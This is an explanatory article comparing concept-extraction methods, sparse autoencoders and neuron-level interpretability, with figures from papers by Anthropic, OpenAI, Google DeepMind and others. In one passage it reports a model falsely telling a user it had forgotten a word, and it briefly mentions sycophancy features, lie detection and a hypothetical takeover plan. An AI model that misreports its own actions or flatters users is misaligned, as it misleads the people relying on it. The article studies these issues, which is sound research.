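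One classifier learned to predict whether a beer's overall rating was favourable. In 994 reviews, people had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste, but the classifier never saw these annotations. With 20 concepts, the concepts that best matched these four aspects had an average F1 score of 47%, where F1 penalises both missed passages and false alarms. The best rival method reached 41%, and all the rivals require a specially designed model. With ten concepts, the scores were 45.5% and 24%. These scores are somewhat inflated, because Jourdan and colleagues used the same annotated reviews to pick the best-matching concepts.

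Adding a ReLU doesn't help when the aim is to explain an existing language model without changing it. Semi-NMF avoids the problem by allowing negative numbers in the dictionary but not in the codes. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers used nearly this method in 2021 to factorize the activations of BERT, an early language model, two years before sparse autoencoders became popular.

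Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, used semi-NMF on a system that captions photographs. Its language model has 6.7 billion parameters, far more than the classifiers in the older work, but they still analyzed one category at a time. For the word "dog", they collected photographs for which both the system and a person had used that word, recorded the activation from which the system produced it, and extracted 20 concepts. One concept separated hot dogs from the animal. Others stood for black or brown coats, long hair, puppies, and dogs running or playing.

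The trade-off between the methods resembled the one in image classifiers. Parekh and colleagues described each concept by the words most associated with it in the language model. For "dog", the average overlap between the word lists of two concepts was 50% with k-means, under 1% with PCA and 9% with semi-NMF. But the words from PCA described new photographs poorly. Semi-NMF's words generally described them best, although a crude method that used the largest activations as concept vectors came close and sometimes did better.

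In the notation used here, they minimised

‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ × (the sum of all amounts in U),

with no negative amounts and no concept vector longer than 1. The number λ sets the strength of the L1 penalty. A common type of sparse autoencoder minimises the same quantity. Apart from the size of the dictionary, the main difference is that Parekh and colleagues searched for the best code for each activation, whereas a sparse autoencoder has an encoder to compute it. This is probably the closest that the two families come to each other.

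Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, made the most direct comparison. They factorized activations from the MLP layers, which contain most of a language model's neurons, in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2. Each dictionary had 100 to 400 concepts learned from general text. They kept only the largest entries of each concept vector and set the rest to zero, so each concept involved a limited number of neurons.

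In the detection test, another language model described each concept from the texts where it was strongest, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. More than 75% of the concepts activated more strongly on the fitting sentences. Overall, semi-NMF did about as well as large, publicly available sparse autoencoders and better than sparse autoencoders of its own size trained on the same data.

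To test steering, they amplified one concept while the model continued the words "I think that". A language model then graded the text on its fluency and how well it expressed the concept. Semi-NMF beat both kinds of sparse autoencoder at every layer they tested. It often matched or beat a method with the advantage of labelled examples, which subtracts the average activation of neutral sentences from that of sentences about the concept.

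The comparison with the public sparse autoencoders is slightly uneven. Shafran and colleagues used all 100 concepts from a small semi-NMF dictionary but a random 100 from each sparse autoencoder's much larger dictionary. The few patterns that best summarise a whole table may be easier to describe and steer with than a random sample of narrow ones. The comparison at equal size avoids this problem, but its sparse autoencoders have only 100 features, far fewer than people normally use.

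Even so, the results suggest that the success of dictionary learning on language models doesn't depend on the autoencoder. They also count against calling the methods interchangeable, since semi-NMF did better with the same data and number of concepts. Nobody knows whether it would still do better with thousands of concepts or more. Shafran and colleagues used fewer than 500 and say that larger dictionaries would need further engineering. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also notes the lack of systematic comparisons at large scale.

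The small dictionaries did show some structure. When Shafran and colleagues factorized the concept vectors themselves, concepts for single days merged into broader ones such as "weekend". The single-day concepts shared a core group of neurons. Amplifying that group in GPT-2 Large raised the model's scores for all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons that belonged only to Monday raised the score for "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered the other six.

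### The encoder as a shortcut

In the equation, U = ψ(A) is one more constraint, but it changes how a method obtains its codes. K-means finds the centre nearest to each activation, and NMF solves a small fitting problem for every new activation. A sparse autoencoder learns a formula during training and afterwards only applies it. Statisticians call this amortized inference, because the computation used to learn the formula is spread over all its later uses.

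Squires and Ravikumar explain that the formula approximates the most probable code for an activation. If the activation is a weighted sum of concept vectors plus Gaussian noise, and the probability of each weight falls exponentially with its size, that code minimises the squared error plus an L1 penalty. Finding it separately for each activation can be slow, so the encoder learns to estimate it.

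The estimate can be systematically wrong. According to Rocchi and colleagues, the encoder is generally a single layer: it computes a weighted sum of the neurons for each concept, applies a ReLU, and may then apply a further sparsity step. Consider the plain version without that last step, and the dictionary with (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal. The codes with the smallest sums are easy to find for three activations:

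- (2, 0) is two parts of the first vector.
- (0, 2) is two parts of the second.
- (1, 1) is 1.41 parts of the diagonal.

The encoder should therefore output zero for the diagonal on the first two activations. The ReLU returns zero only if their weighted sums for the diagonal are zero or less. But (1, 1) lies halfway between them, so its weighted sum is the average of theirs and can't be positive either. The encoder must either miss the diagonal in (1, 1) or wrongly detect it in at least one of the other two. A separate fit for each activation gets all three right, and an encoder with more layers, like the one Fel, Boutin and colleagues used, could too.

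For a given dictionary and sparsity rule, an encoder can at best match the result of fitting each code separately. The encoder's limits also affect the dictionary, because the two normally train together and the dictionary adapts to the codes the encoder can produce. Squires and Ravikumar describe learning the dictionary first and training an encoder for it afterwards. Other researchers drop the encoder and return to sparse coding, the older practice of fitting each code separately.

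In return, the encoder makes large datasets easier to handle. A factorization stores a row of U for every activation it learns from, while an encoder stays the same size however many activations pass through it. One can also differentiate the encoder directly, so tracing a concept back to the input doesn't require the implicit differentiation that CRAFT needs. Shafran and colleagues, however, see the stored codes as an advantage of semi-NMF, because the codes record which tokens contributed to each concept.

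The equation also takes the activation table as given and doesn't fix the number of concepts, so it applies equally well to 20 concepts from photographs of dogs and to millions from general text. It does not measure whether a concept affects the model's output. Fel, Boutin and colleagues treat that question separately and prove that certain importance scores are optimal at the last layer.

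## The case that scale made a different instrument

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), by the Anthropic researchers who made sparse autoencoders popular, describes its decomposition as an ordinary matrix factorization but argues that the problem changes once the dictionary has more concept vectors than the activation has numbers. With 25 vectors for 2,048 neurons, a routine fit determines the amount of each vector, but with 4,096 vectors for 512 neurons, countless combinations fit equally well, and the method has to work out which few concepts produced the activation.

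The older dictionaries are also overcomplete once the classes are combined, but the class label narrows the choice to 25 vectors, so no method has to search the combined dictionary. A sparse autoencoder for a language model has no class label to narrow the choice.

### More concepts than dimensions

The reason for wanting so many vectors is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an earlier Anthropic paper, developed with small artificial networks. According to the hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and needs to represent three concepts. It can space their vectors 120 degrees apart:

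(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

If only the first concept is present, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three vectors are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, which gives the correct result. If the first two concepts are present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and its dot product with each of their vectors is 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, their vectors sum to (0, 0), which is also the activation when no concept is present.

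The arrangement works only if the concepts rarely occur together. That is plausible for language, since most sentences have nothing to do with DNA or the Golden Gate Bridge. The 2022 experiments showed that networks can learn such arrangements when the useful concepts are rare in the data. A space with thousands of dimensions also has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, which keeps the interference small.

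PCA with two concept vectors would reconstruct every activation in this example exactly. But its vectors must be at right angles, so at most one of them could match a real concept. If language models use superposition, a small factorization can't recover all their concepts, no matter how low its error is, but an overcomplete dictionary might.

One of the clearest examples in Bricken and colleagues' work is a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data, but 81% of the tokens where the feature is active and 98% of those where it is strongly active. The concept vector has sizeable entries for 27 neurons. The neuron that behaves most like the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Superposition would explain this, because a text is rarely in two languages at once.

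Anthropic's researchers had first hoped to train models without superposition, for instance by letting only one neuron fire at a time. Individual neurons still responded to unrelated things, and Bricken and colleagues explain why with a model that has a single on-off neuron. Four kinds of text, A to D, are equally common, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, which lowers the loss to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the mixed neuron.

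This persuaded them to take models as they are and look for the concepts afterwards. But it also means that a neuron with mixed meanings isn't evidence of superposition on its own. And if neurons in language models are as easy to interpret as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues found, there is less for superposition to explain than researchers assumed in 2023.

### Inside a sparse autoencoder

The encoder computes an amount for each feature i, and the decoder adds up the concept vectors:

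fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here x is the activation, x̂ is its reconstruction and dᵢ is the concept vector of feature i. The encoder detects the feature with a second vector, the weights wᵢ, which can differ from dᵢ, for example to avoid reacting to an overlapping concept. The offset bᵢ is a number, and if it is negative, the feature stays at zero until x matches wᵢ strongly enough. The vector c is the same for every activation.

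Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their autoencoders to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₘ‖dₘ‖).

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the L1 penalty. Multiplying each amount by the length of its concept vector stops training from lowering the penalty just by lengthening the vectors.

Training starts from random concept vectors and repeats the following steps:

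1. Run some text through the language model, which itself doesn't change, and record a batch of activations at one layer.
2. Encode each activation and rebuild it from its code.
3. Average the loss over the batch.
4. Calculate how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, offset and concept vector, and adjust them all slightly in the direction that lowers it.

Batch sizes vary widely. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, used batches of 4,096 activations. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, used 131,072 for most of its experiments.

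The L1 penalty makes the encoder's feature amounts too low, a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose the activation is (1, 0), the only active feature has the vector (1, 0), and λ is 0.2. The correct amount, 1, gives no reconstruction error and a penalty of 0.2. But an amount of 0.9 gives a lower total loss, 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, so training moves the encoder towards 0.9. Templeton and colleagues believe that shrinkage significantly harms their autoencoders.

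Two later designs avoid the L1 penalty. TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted from a 2013 design, keeps the k largest amounts and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs only the reconstruction error. JumpReLU sets amounts below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training sets a separate threshold for each feature, and the loss includes a penalty on the number of active features. Because that number changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate one. The table applies the three rules to two activations in an autoencoder with four features.

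| Encoder's values before the rule | ReLU | TopK with k = 2 | JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 0.9, 0.7, −0.5 | 3.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0 | 3.0, 0.9, 0, 0 | 3.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0 |
| 2.0, 0.3, 0.1, −1.0 | 2.0, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 2.0, 0.3, 0, 0 | 2.0, 0, 0, 0 |

TopK keeps the same number of features for every activation, so it drops a fairly strong feature from the first activation and keeps a weak one in the second. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably not ideal. However, TopK lets a researcher set the number of active features directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. Gao and colleagues found TopK best overall in their comparison, while McDougall and colleagues consider JumpReLU slightly better than the alternatives.

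### Features that never fire

In all three designs, a feature with an amount of zero contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so training on the main loss does not adjust it. A feature that is zero for every input can get stuck there. Bricken and colleagues periodically checked for such "dead" features and reset their encoder weights to match activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

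The share of dead features grew with the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it didn't fire once in 10 million tokens. By this standard, about 2% of features were dead in their 1-million-feature dictionary, 35% in the 4-million-feature dictionary and 65% in the 34-million-feature dictionary. The largest dictionary therefore had only about 12 million working features.

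Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of features die when they took no precautions. They found two effective remedies. One is to start training with each feature's encoder weights pointing in the same direction as its concept vector. The other is an extra loss term that trains a selection of dead features, typically 512 at a time, to reconstruct what the live features missed. This term adds about 10% to the computation. In their largest dictionary, only 7% of the 16 million features were dead, which left about 15 million working. OpenAI's dictionary therefore had more working features than Anthropic's, despite being half the nominal size.

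### Why Anthropic chose a weak algorithm

Bricken and colleagues call the sparse autoencoder a "weak" dictionary learning algorithm, but they preferred it to the stronger, standard algorithms, several of which they had tried. One of their two reasons was practical. An autoencoder can easily handle billions of activations, and they thought that finding the concepts of a model trained on varied text would require that much data. More data also made the features look sharper and easier to interpret.

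The second reason is that a strong algorithm could extract concepts that the model itself cannot detect. Recovering a sparse code exactly from an overcomplete dictionary is NP-hard, and a language model doesn't solve such a problem at every layer. The encoder computes weighted sums followed by a ReLU, which is almost exactly what the model's own MLP layers do, so if the encoder can detect a concept, the next part of the model probably can too.

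On this view, the encoder's inability to find the best code is a safeguard, though it looks like a defect when the aim is to minimise the error. The argument is reasonable, but it shows only that the model could read the concept, not that it does. Later layers working together may also be able to read concepts that a single encoder layer misses.

### From thousands of features to millions

The first experiments were small. Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with one layer of 512 neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens. They recorded 8 billion of its activations and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, although most of their analysis concerns one with 4,096. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues independently developed the approach and published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) a few weeks earlier. They used small models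 with several layers, and their encoder and decoder shared weights.

Nobody knew whether the method would work on a commercial model. Templeton and colleagues tested it on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. They used activations from the middle of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. They chose the residual stream because it has fewer numbers than an MLP layer and so takes less compute, and the middle because they expected to find abstract concepts there. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

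A month later, Gao and colleagues reported a dictionary for OpenAI's GPT-4, trained on activations for 40 billion tokens from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. The dictionary was so large that they split it into 512 parts for training. The compute needed to train an autoencoder is roughly proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Both teams studied the trade-off between features and steps using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to smaller runs.

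Training sparse autoencoders was too expensive for most outside researchers, so Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues released more than 400 of them for Google's Gemma 2 models in *Gemma Scope* (2024). These covered every layer of the two smaller models and some layers of the largest. McDougall and colleagues then covered every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's announcement of that release, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over 1 trillion trained parameters. These totals include related tools that trace computations from one layer to another.

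*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, provides sparse autoencoders for every layer of seven of the team's models. The team trained them on its own unpublished data, and six of the seven models are versions not yet trained to follow instructions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents another set, trained on public data, for the instruction-trained Qwen3 models.

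| Source | Date | Model | Layers covered | Features in the largest dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | October 2023 | One-layer model | Its only layer | 131,072 |
| Templeton and colleagues | May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | One | About 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues | June 2024 | GPT-4 | One | About 16 million |
| McDougall and colleagues | December 2025 | Gemma 3, five sizes | All | About 1 million, at four layers per model |
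| *Qwen-Scope* | May 2026 | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, seven models | All | About 131,000 |

The largest single dictionaries among these date from 2024, and the growth since then has been in coverage. *Qwen-Scope* has two autoencoders for each layer, 544 in all, with about 37 million features. Their combined size is close to that of Anthropic's single dictionary for one layer, and many of the *Qwen-Scope* features presumably overlap.

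Templeton and colleagues think even 34 million features is probably too few by orders of magnitude. They also think that finding every feature in every layer with existing methods would take much more computing power than training the model did.

### What nobody was looking for

Supporters of the larger dictionaries point mainly to the features they contain. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fires when code contains a mistake. Templeton and colleagues first noticed it on a variable misspelt as "rihgt" in a short Python program. It also fired on the same mistake in two other programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence. Another feature fires on the names of functions that add numbers, including functions that do so only by calling another function.

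Many features responded to the same concept in different languages, and some also responded to pictures of it, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. The larger dictionaries also included rarer concepts. Those with 4 million and 34 million features contained a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest dictionary, and some features represented individual people, such as the aviator Amelia Earhart and the chemist Rosalind Franklin.

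The features didn't simply duplicate the model's neurons. Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the sampled features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

The best example of an unexpected concept comes from a test of honesty. When a user asked the model to forget a word, it replied that it had, although a model of this kind can't do that. Just before the reply, a feature for inner conflict and dilemmas was active. Raising this feature to twice its highest normal value made the model reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget it. Templeton and colleagues say they might not have thought to look for inner conflict here.

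ACE could already uncover unexpected concepts, such as that basketball players' jerseys mattered more than the ball, but a large dictionary has a wider range. An analyst using ACE has to choose a class before starting, whereas one large dictionary is available for any later question, and a prompt or two is often enough to find the relevant features. Templeton and colleagues also built concept vectors by subtracting one activation from another, using the same few examples they had used to find certain features. They couldn't interpret any of these vectors, and most failed to steer the model as intended. With so few examples and cases, however, the comparison is weak evidence of how well such vectors work when someone has collected proper data.

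### The Golden Gate Bridge

The most famous feature comes from the dictionary of 34 million features. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and its weaker ones include other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In each language, this feature had a higher average activation than any other. It also responded to images of the bridge.

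To steer the model, they fixed the feature at a chosen value while the model was producing its answer. This amounts to replacing the activation x with

x + αd,

where d is the concept vector and α is the difference between the chosen amount and the normal one. When they set the feature to ten times its highest recorded value, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

The experiment tests the label in a new way. The researchers had named the feature after the texts that activate it, and the autoencoder never saw the model's output in training. They then used the feature in a conversation that had nothing to do with bridges. If the feature had been only a pattern in the input, there would have been no reason for the output to turn to bridges.

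The same method has practical uses. *Qwen-Scope* describes a model that mixed Chinese into an answer to an English prompt. A feature for Chinese text was highly active, and suppressing it kept the answer in English.

Steering doesn't depend on scale, however. Shafran, Geiger and Geva steered models with semi-NMF dictionaries of a few hundred concepts, and this worked better than steering with sparse autoencoders. Setting a feature to ten times its highest recorded value also takes it far outside its normal range, so the experiment shows what the vector can do to the model but not how the model ordinarily uses it. Switching a feature off is less artificial. When Bricken and colleagues switched off their Arabic feature, the small model became worse at predicting Arabic script.

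### Whether the features belong to the model

However, a dictionary can be huge and readable without consisting of the model's own concepts. Training rewards an autoencoder for rebuilding activations from few features. Text is full of regularities, and activations reflect the text, so a large enough dictionary should find many recognisable patterns whether or not the model computes with them. Low reconstruction error is also weak evidence when the dictionary is overcomplete, for the reasons given in the previous section.

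The contents of the dictionaries also depend on the data. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept's chance of having its own feature was closely tied to how often it occurred in text. They had trained the autoencoders on text much like Sonnet's own training data, so they couldn't tell how much of this relationship came from the model and how much from the autoencoder.

Neither Anthropic paper claims to have settled the matter. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models consist of features or features are just a convenient description, although they leaned towards the first view after finding similar features in a second model trained from a different random start. Templeton and colleagues say they lack a rigorous way to check whether their features capture what the model computes.

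Gao and colleagues measured how much their dictionary leaves out by replacing GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions. On a common scale, where 0% is GPT-4's performance with those activations set to zero and 100% is its normal performance, it scored 98.2%. But its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

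## The case that larger dictionaries left the main problems unsolved

On 5 May 2024, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders. Templeton and colleagues published the paper later that month, and Casper compared it with his list in *EIS XIII* (2024). By his count, it fulfilled three predictions and missed seven. The experiments with safety-related features fulfilled one by providing a proof of concept for a useful kind of task. The missed predictions included finding and removing a harmful behaviour about as well as other methods can.

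Casper also scored the paper, giving it 1 − p points for each fulfilled prediction and −p for each unfulfilled one, where p was the probability Casper had assigned to that prediction. The ten probabilities added up to 3.74 expected successes and Casper counted 3, so the total was −0.74. The shortfall is small, and Casper was both forecaster and judge. The individual results are more informative. Every prediction above 50% came true and every one below 50% failed, so Casper had foreseen both what the paper would demonstrate and what it would leave out.

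### More examples without a better test

Casper criticised the evidence more than the method. Templeton and colleagues presented striking features that they had selected themselves, which doesn't show how often the method fails. An engineer who wants to remove a behaviour also needs to know whether a sparse autoencoder does it better than retraining the model, editing its weights or using a concept vector from labelled examples. Casper also objected to broad claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", and to the omission of earlier research on interpretability illusions, which had found that a neuron's apparent meaning can change with the dataset.

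Dictionaries grew from 25 concepts to 34 million, but the ways of checking them changed far less, which supports this complaint. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions and measured how much worse the model performed, repeating on a language model what Zhang and colleagues had done with ICE in 2020. Pushing an activation along a concept vector to see whether the output changes goes back to Kim and colleagues in 2017. Having language models write and test the descriptions of features, however, was new.

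A larger dictionary can lower the reconstruction error without helping with two other problems. A sparse autoencoder gives each feature a single direction, so when a model represents the weekdays as a circle, the autoencoder has to split them into separate features, and nothing in the dictionary indicates that they form a circle. It also describes the activation at a layer without explaining how the network's weights produced it.

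One reader of Casper's post examined a feature that Templeton and colleagues had labelled as the concept of advanced AI threatening humanity. Among its weakest activations was a passage about machines programmed to destroy all technology other than their own. Anyone using the feature as an alarm would need to set a very low activation threshold to catch this passage, which could cause many false alarms. The reader admitted picking the example by hand, so it has the same weakness as the examples being criticised.

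*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a commentator's guide to the field, gives a bleak account of the following year. Different teams' dictionaries for the same model did not match, and a feature that researchers had taken to mean "God" could fire on any vaguely awe-inspiring text. The dictionaries generally did no better than simpler methods in practical applications such as lie detection, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported disappointing results.

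Casper proposed a test of success in which researchers would choose a set of changes to a model in advance, make them with a sparse autoencoder, and compare the results with those of the best alternatives. The reader who examined the feature for threatening AI also suggested holding the features for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, at a chosen value and measuring the effect on a sycophancy benchmark. Clearly beating the alternatives on tasks chosen beforehand would refute the sceptical view.

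As Casper acknowledged, such a comparison has to account for the resources each method needs. Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute but using it afterwards takes little, while many rival methods need new data or training for each task. A dictionary could therefore perform worse on any single task and still be worthwhile for someone with hundreds of tasks.

The main reply is that a young method has to work at scale before it can compete. Another reader pointed out that sparse autoencoders could have done worse on a large commercial model because larger dictionaries are harder to train, or they could have done better because a larger model might need superposition less. Only an AI company could test this on its own model, but outsiders could run many of the other experiments.

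This reply justifies doing the scaling experiment first, but it doesn't explain why the comparisons were so limited. Building concept vectors from a proper set of labelled examples would have taken far fewer resources than training a dictionary of 34 million features. If the reply is right, larger dictionaries should gradually catch up with simpler methods. Outsiders can now check this with the public dictionaries for the Gemma models.

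Casper doesn't think research on sparse autoencoders is misguided, and cites other researchers' work as proof that the autoencoders can help with some tasks that weren't cherry-picked. The disagreement is mostly about how long researchers can keep producing demonstrations before they should provide a comparison.

### Neurons that may not need a dictionary

Cammarata questions whether a second dictionary is needed at all, which Casper does not. The cat-and-car neuron, which had helped persuade researchers that networks mix unrelated concepts, now looks to Cammarata like a detector of V shapes. It also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes lower its activation. On this reading, the neuron always had one meaning, and people missed it because they were looking for an object instead of a shape.

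Cammarata's general explanation for such neurons is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related meanings during training, as a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these meanings would call the neuron a mixture.

Superposition and recursive generalization imply different things about small networks. If a network mixes unrelated concepts because it runs out of neurons, a smaller one should mix more of them. Cammarata trained an improved image classifier at sizes spanning a 300-fold range and found no such effect. A single neuron covered many kinds of car in the small versions, while the large versions had separate neurons for specific cars. This is better evidence than any reinterpretation of a single neuron, although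 it comes from image classifiers and the dispute is mainly about language models.

Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Counting poles makes the standard easier to meet, because a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two successes.

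The figure also depends on how weak an activation the auditor considers. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which an auditor could count as the same job or as additional ones. An audit can also make a neuron seem more mixed than it is. Some of that neuron's apparently unrelated activations occurred where the next word was "boat", but the auditing tool used only the preceding text, so it missed the connection. In small samples limited to strong activations, Cammarata found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata considers all these percentages rough and nearly left them out of the essay.

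A second audit helps separate the effect of better models from that of better tools. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata re-examined the same model with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The model hadn't changed, so the difference must come from the tools and the standard of judgment. *I Can See Everything*, a newsletter post broadly favourable to the essay, warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

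### How researchers responded

Some OpenAI employees called the essay a historic moment, but interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. *I Can See Everything* quotes an observer who noticed this split and said that Leo Gao, who led the work on the GPT-4 dictionary, was among those who thought the essay was merely fine. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought that the definition of a single meaning was too loose and that several of the examples still looked mixed.

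Nanda also objects that even if every neuron had a clear label, a list of their separate meanings couldn't guarantee a complete account of the model, because neurons might mean something different in combination. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The same objection applies to the features of a sparse autoencoder.

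Tigges and colleagues, Cammarata among them, followed with measurements on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many blocks of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested these in three ways:

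- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- They switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- They wrote new text from the description, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

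The last two tests are more impressive because a vague description can be enough to distinguish the passages that activate a neuron most from random ones, but not to predict its activation on each token. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons really are mixed.

The sparsity result may not carry over to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, still well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept, but the number of neurons per token rose about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore have clearer neurons and still need longer explanations for each prediction.

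testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, questions the choice of text. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate bad behaviour in situations that nobody has seen, and a description that works on ordinary text may not hold there.

### Judging a neuron by what it adds

Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined neurons by their outputs. Whenever a neuron in an MLP layer fires, it adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks like a mixture when judged by its inputs, but in both cases it adds the token "John", which its automatically written description doesn't mention.

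This example clarifies their finding that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron can fire on unrelated inputs and still fit this finding, as long as what it adds makes sense as one concept. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The storage of facts was spread out but still readable, since making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

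*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) made the kind of comparison that Casper had asked for. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. These are respectable results for vectors that need no training.

### What would follow from readable neurons

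Neurons would become the baseline for both families of method. They form a dictionary that reconstructs their layer's activations perfectly, and nobody has to choose its size or worry about initialization. ICE and CRAFT would be useful mainly as summaries, since 25 concepts are easier to read than 2,048 neurons. Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder on an MLP layer would have to show that its features are clearer than the neurons or reveal something the neurons miss.

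Even if every neuron had a single, distinct meaning, there could still be superposition in the rest of the model. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, but its residual stream has only 1,600 dimensions, so at most 1,600 of the vectors that the neurons add can be at right angles to one another. The neurons' contributions would therefore have to overlap in the residual stream. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders there, and readable neurons elsewhere don't make its activations easy to separate. Dan Balsam, the chief technology officer of Goodfire, where Cammarata works, told The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that MLP layers are already fairly tractable. But he predicted that the residual stream and the attention layers, which move information between tokens, would each need a different method.

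Neurons are not necessarily the best units in every network. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the most important principal components gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than the most important neurons. AlexNet predates many of the design improvements that Cammarata credits with making neurons readable, so both findings can be right.

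### Where the views part

The researchers who see one method under different constraints, the supporters of scale, Casper and Cammarata disagree on points that evidence can help to settle:

- Whether the new features come from the sparse autoencoder itself or from training on general text instead of one class at a time.
- Whether the model sets the number of concepts, as both superposition and readable neurons would suggest, or the analyst chooses it for convenience.
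- Whether a second training run finds the same concepts, as it should if they belong to the model.
- Whether the features reflect what the model has learned, which researchers have tested by training autoencoders on networks with random weights.
- Whether a concept's importance can be measured in the middle of a network as reliably as at its last layer.
- How much of a feature's or neuron's activity a name has to cover, and whether the name should describe what sets it off or what it adds to the output.
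- Whether extracted concepts beat simpler methods on tasks that someone chose in advance.

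## One class at a time or the whole dataset

Fel and colleagues show six concepts that CRAFT extracts for the class "chain saw": the engine, the saw blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. The list is short and easy to read. It concerns a single decision, because the network classified every photograph used to produce it as a chain saw.

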